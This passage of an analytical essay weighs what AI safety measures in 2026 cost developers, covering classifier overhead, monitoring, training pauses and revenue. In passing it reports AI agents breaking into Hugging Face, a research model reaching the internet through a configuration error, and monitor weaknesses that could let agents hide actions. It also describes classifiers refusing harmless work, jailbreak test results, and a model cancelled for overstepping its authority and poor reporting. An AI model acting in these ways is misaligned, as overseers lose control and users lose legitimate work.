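The clauses show that three leading developers expect situations in which they would not want to keep a safety commitment alone, or at least want to reserve the right not to. This is some evidence of competitive pressure, but a company loses little by reserving a right it may never use, and its lawyers might want the clause even if its managers never expected to use it. Anthropic's condition concerns a pause in development, which could last for months and cost far more than a safeguard that adds 3 percent to computing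 costs. A company without a lead can refuse to pause and still pay for the safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026, even though rivals were close behind.

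## What safeguards have cost and what happened to companies that paid

Both companies also pay for safeguards every time a customer sends a request, and these costs are easier to measure than the cost of a pause. The best-documented costs come from Anthropic's classifiers, smaller AI models that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about a year, Anthropic cut the computing cost the classifiers add from 24 percent to about 1 percent.

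### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier to read users' messages and another to read Claude's answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it needed 23.7 percent more computing than Claude alone. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of test attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

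*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later designs. The first replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50 percent more. The second put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of that one and passed on only the traffic it flagged, about 10 percent. The pair costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of what the expensive classifier would cost if it checked everything. The latest design uses a probe for the first check. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing.

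| Design | Extra computing | Share of Anthropic's revenue, early 2025 | Share of revenue, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 23.7% | 21% | 3.6% |
| One classifier that reads both | about 36% | 31% | 5% |
| A cheap classifier first | about 7% | 6% | 1% |
| A probe first | about 1% | 0.9% | 0.15% |

The computing figures in the middle two rows are estimates from ratios in the paper. The last two columns use Anthropic's serving costs, which were 88 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 percent a year later. They also assume that the classifiers check all of Claude's traffic.

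In early 2025, the first version of Anthropic's classifiers would have taken 21 cents of each dollar of revenue, when the company kept only 12 cents after serving costs. Cunningham and colleagues plausibly write that the system's computing cost and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of that version. Leike, a co-author of the paper, had suggested in 2022 that even a 10 percent cost might be prohibitive. He had also expected competition to push developers to make safeguards cheaper, and Anthropic did this with its classifiers instead of abandoning them. The latest version also protects better. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the rate for the original design. The new system wrongly refuses about one harmless request in 2,000.

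Anthropic's staff made these measurements, and the 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. A classifier of the same size would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small model, about 5 percent if that model cost a fifth as much to run. Profit margins are also probably thinnest on small models.

### Harmless requests that safeguards block

Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader classifiers, which sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" until the company had more precise classifiers. Anthropic avoided a delay for all its customers by giving its biology customers a worse product. On August 7 it introduced a retrained classifier, which sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Professional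 work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

The average burden looks small. Tech Jack Solutions cites an early figure from Anthropic that the classifiers diverted a request in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Separate limits on help with building advanced AI models affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic, but users could not see when they applied, and the limits caused enough anger for Anthropic to apologize. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and Anthropic made the limits visible.

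A stricter cybersecurity classifier followed in July, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The testing group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind attributed the drop to requests being diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified the result, and BridgeMind's explanation seems incomplete, because Opus 4.8 scored only a few points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. If most of the debugging tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, the score should have been close to what Opus 4.8 gets on its own.

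Safeguards also use staff who could have worked on something else. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic still extended the safeguards to cheaper models. Nolan reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September at a lower price than its predecessor, came with the same tier of cybersecurity, biology and AI development safeguards as the flagship Fable 5.1. Efficiency gains evidently saved more than the safeguards cost. A rival with the same gains and no safeguards could have charged slightly less.

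### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its own research at a much higher cost. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, but monitoring a tenth would increase its total computing by 2 percent, and monitoring half would increase it by 10 percent.

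An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools get similar monitoring, which OpenAI describes in the model's system card as having a "significant compute cost", without giving a figure. If that cost is also 20 percent, and serving costs are 40 percent of the price, the monitoring would take 8 percent of the revenue from these requests, near the top of the range for a small safety cost. Yet OpenAI launched Astra at the same list price as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and by November it was selling Astra's successor for 20 percent less. OpenAI could evidently bear the cost, though it may have done so at a loss to keep its customers.

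Spending on monitoring does not guarantee that it works. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

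### OpenAI's two training pauses

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. Much of its research clearly continued. It also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but experiments can be very small, so research may still have slowed.

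GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 and tied with Fable 5.1 after Artificial Analysis revised its scores. The delay did not leave OpenAI far behind, though Astra might have ranked first for a while if it had come out in August.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and warned that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm to a business customer than to a consumer.

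The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It ended on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During those 11 days OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. A company can keep selling its existing models while it pauses training of the next one. Any commercial damage would come later, if the next model is late or weaker than it could have been.

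The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have fallen about one point behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The actual loss was probably smaller because much of its research continued, though the delay to the largest training run may have added to it.

OpenAI also accepted a restriction that outlasted the pause. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports, and its agents practise on stored copies of web pages. It is too early to tell whether this will make them worse at using the real web, but if it does, the restriction could set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did.

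A developer that paused long enough to miss a whole generation of models would risk far more of its revenue than one that was three weeks late. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models launched in the previous six months, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public*, though some customers would have kept paying for older models if the new ones had not appeared.

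### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less inclined to avoid work but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation just before its developer conference and gave no new release date.

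The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch. It ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index, but the cancelled model might have held first place for a few weeks. OpenAI's accounts for this period are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many customers bought a rival's model in the meantime and how many used GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

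OpenAI's cancellation shows that a leading developer will give up a major release during a price war. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same for a safeguard that protects only people who aren't its customers. A business that gives an agent a long task also wants it to stay within its instructions and report honestly, so OpenAI may have expected the model to disappoint its customers.

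### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, its best model, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the model from everyone for 19 days, until July 1. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintains that weaker models, including some from its rivals, could do the same things.

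The suspension shows what can happen when a developer withdraws its strongest model while its rivals keep selling theirs, although Anthropic did not choose to bear it as a safety cost. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The suspension took up the last 19 days of the second quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve, kept rising into July. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension and could still use older Claude models. A company that withdrew a model its customers had relied on for months would probably lose more.

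When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic did not have enough computing capacity to offer it without limits. The company restricted subscribers' use and planned to charge them separately for it after a week. An Anthropic engineer suggested that the model would return to the standard plans when "capacity allows", according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

### Customers that Anthropic turned away

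The largest sacrifice of revenue with a published figure was Anthropic's decision in August to cut off customers who violated its policies. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the company's revenue of about $33 billion in those nine months. Some of the violations may have had little to do with safety, since a company's policies can also cover matters such as where customers are located.

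On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, it had argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without slowing down.

### What happened to revenue and funding

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives these figures and a reported figure for July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the company's own figures for September and October. The growth rates below use each figure as the end-of-month value.

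| Period in 2026 | Annualized revenue at the end | Average growth per month | Safety costs and restrictions in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | $47 billion | 39% | Classifiers on Claude |
| June and July | over $65 billion | 18% | Fable 5 suspended for 19 days, then stricter classifiers |
| August and September | $71 billion | 5% | Anthropic cuts off customers and pauses some training; OpenAI's pauses |
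| October | $81 billion | 14% | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |

Growth was slowest in August and September, perhaps partly because Anthropic had cut off some customers. If those customers accounted for 6 percent of the $65 billion, losing them removed about $3.9 billion a year. Without that loss, growth would have been about 7 percent a month instead of 5, still much slower than before. OpenAI's price cuts may also have slowed growth, as may complaints about the quality of Anthropic's models.

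If OpenAI's caution had driven many business customers to Anthropic, Anthropic should have grown faster during or soon after the pauses. Its growth slowed after the first pause. It grew faster in October, after the second pause and the cancelled release, but it had also just launched Opus 5.5 at a lower price. In the chatbot market, ChatGPT's September web visits stayed close to their peak, even though OpenAI had paused training for a third of the month. Most consumers would have had no way to notice the pause.

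Investors kept offering Anthropic huge sums. It raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it set a share price range that valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, counting options and other potential shares. Some investors had lowered their own valuations from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, but they did so after seeing details of Anthropic's finances. Grandhi notes that shareholders will have little say over decisions that put safety ahead of profit, because seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and an independent body can elect most of the board.

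Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year after September 30, about as much as its annualized revenue on that date. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a few bad months, but a lasting loss of customers would be much harder to absorb.

### Losses that rapid growth can hide

A company that grows by 14 percent a month recovers from losing 3 percent of its revenue in about a week, 10 percent in less than four weeks, and half in more than five months. If safeguards had suddenly driven away half of Anthropic's customers, the loss would be visible in its revenue figures, but a loss of a few percent could have happened without showing up there.

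A gradual loss would be harder to see, even if it were large. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold between December and May, while demand for AI was rising across the industry. If revenue would have grown sixfold without the company's safeguards, then the safeguards reduced its May revenue by about 13 percent, but the company would still look successful.

The shortage of computing also hides losses. When Anthropic cut off customers in August, it could use the freed chips to serve others whose use it had been rationing. A company with idle chips would have lost the whole 5 to 7 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some research at the same time in August, so neither could gain much on the other. A developer that paused alone might fare worse.

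The public record also favours safeguards that companies kept or were proud to announce over those they quietly decided against.

Nobody has observed the same company both with and without a safeguard over the same months, but Anthropic could approximate that comparison with its usage records, which no one else has. Its August update affected only biology and stopped most wrongful diversions of biology requests at once. If use of Fable 5 grew much more among students and doctors than among programmers in the following weeks, the difference would roughly measure the business Anthropic had lost because of the earlier classifier.
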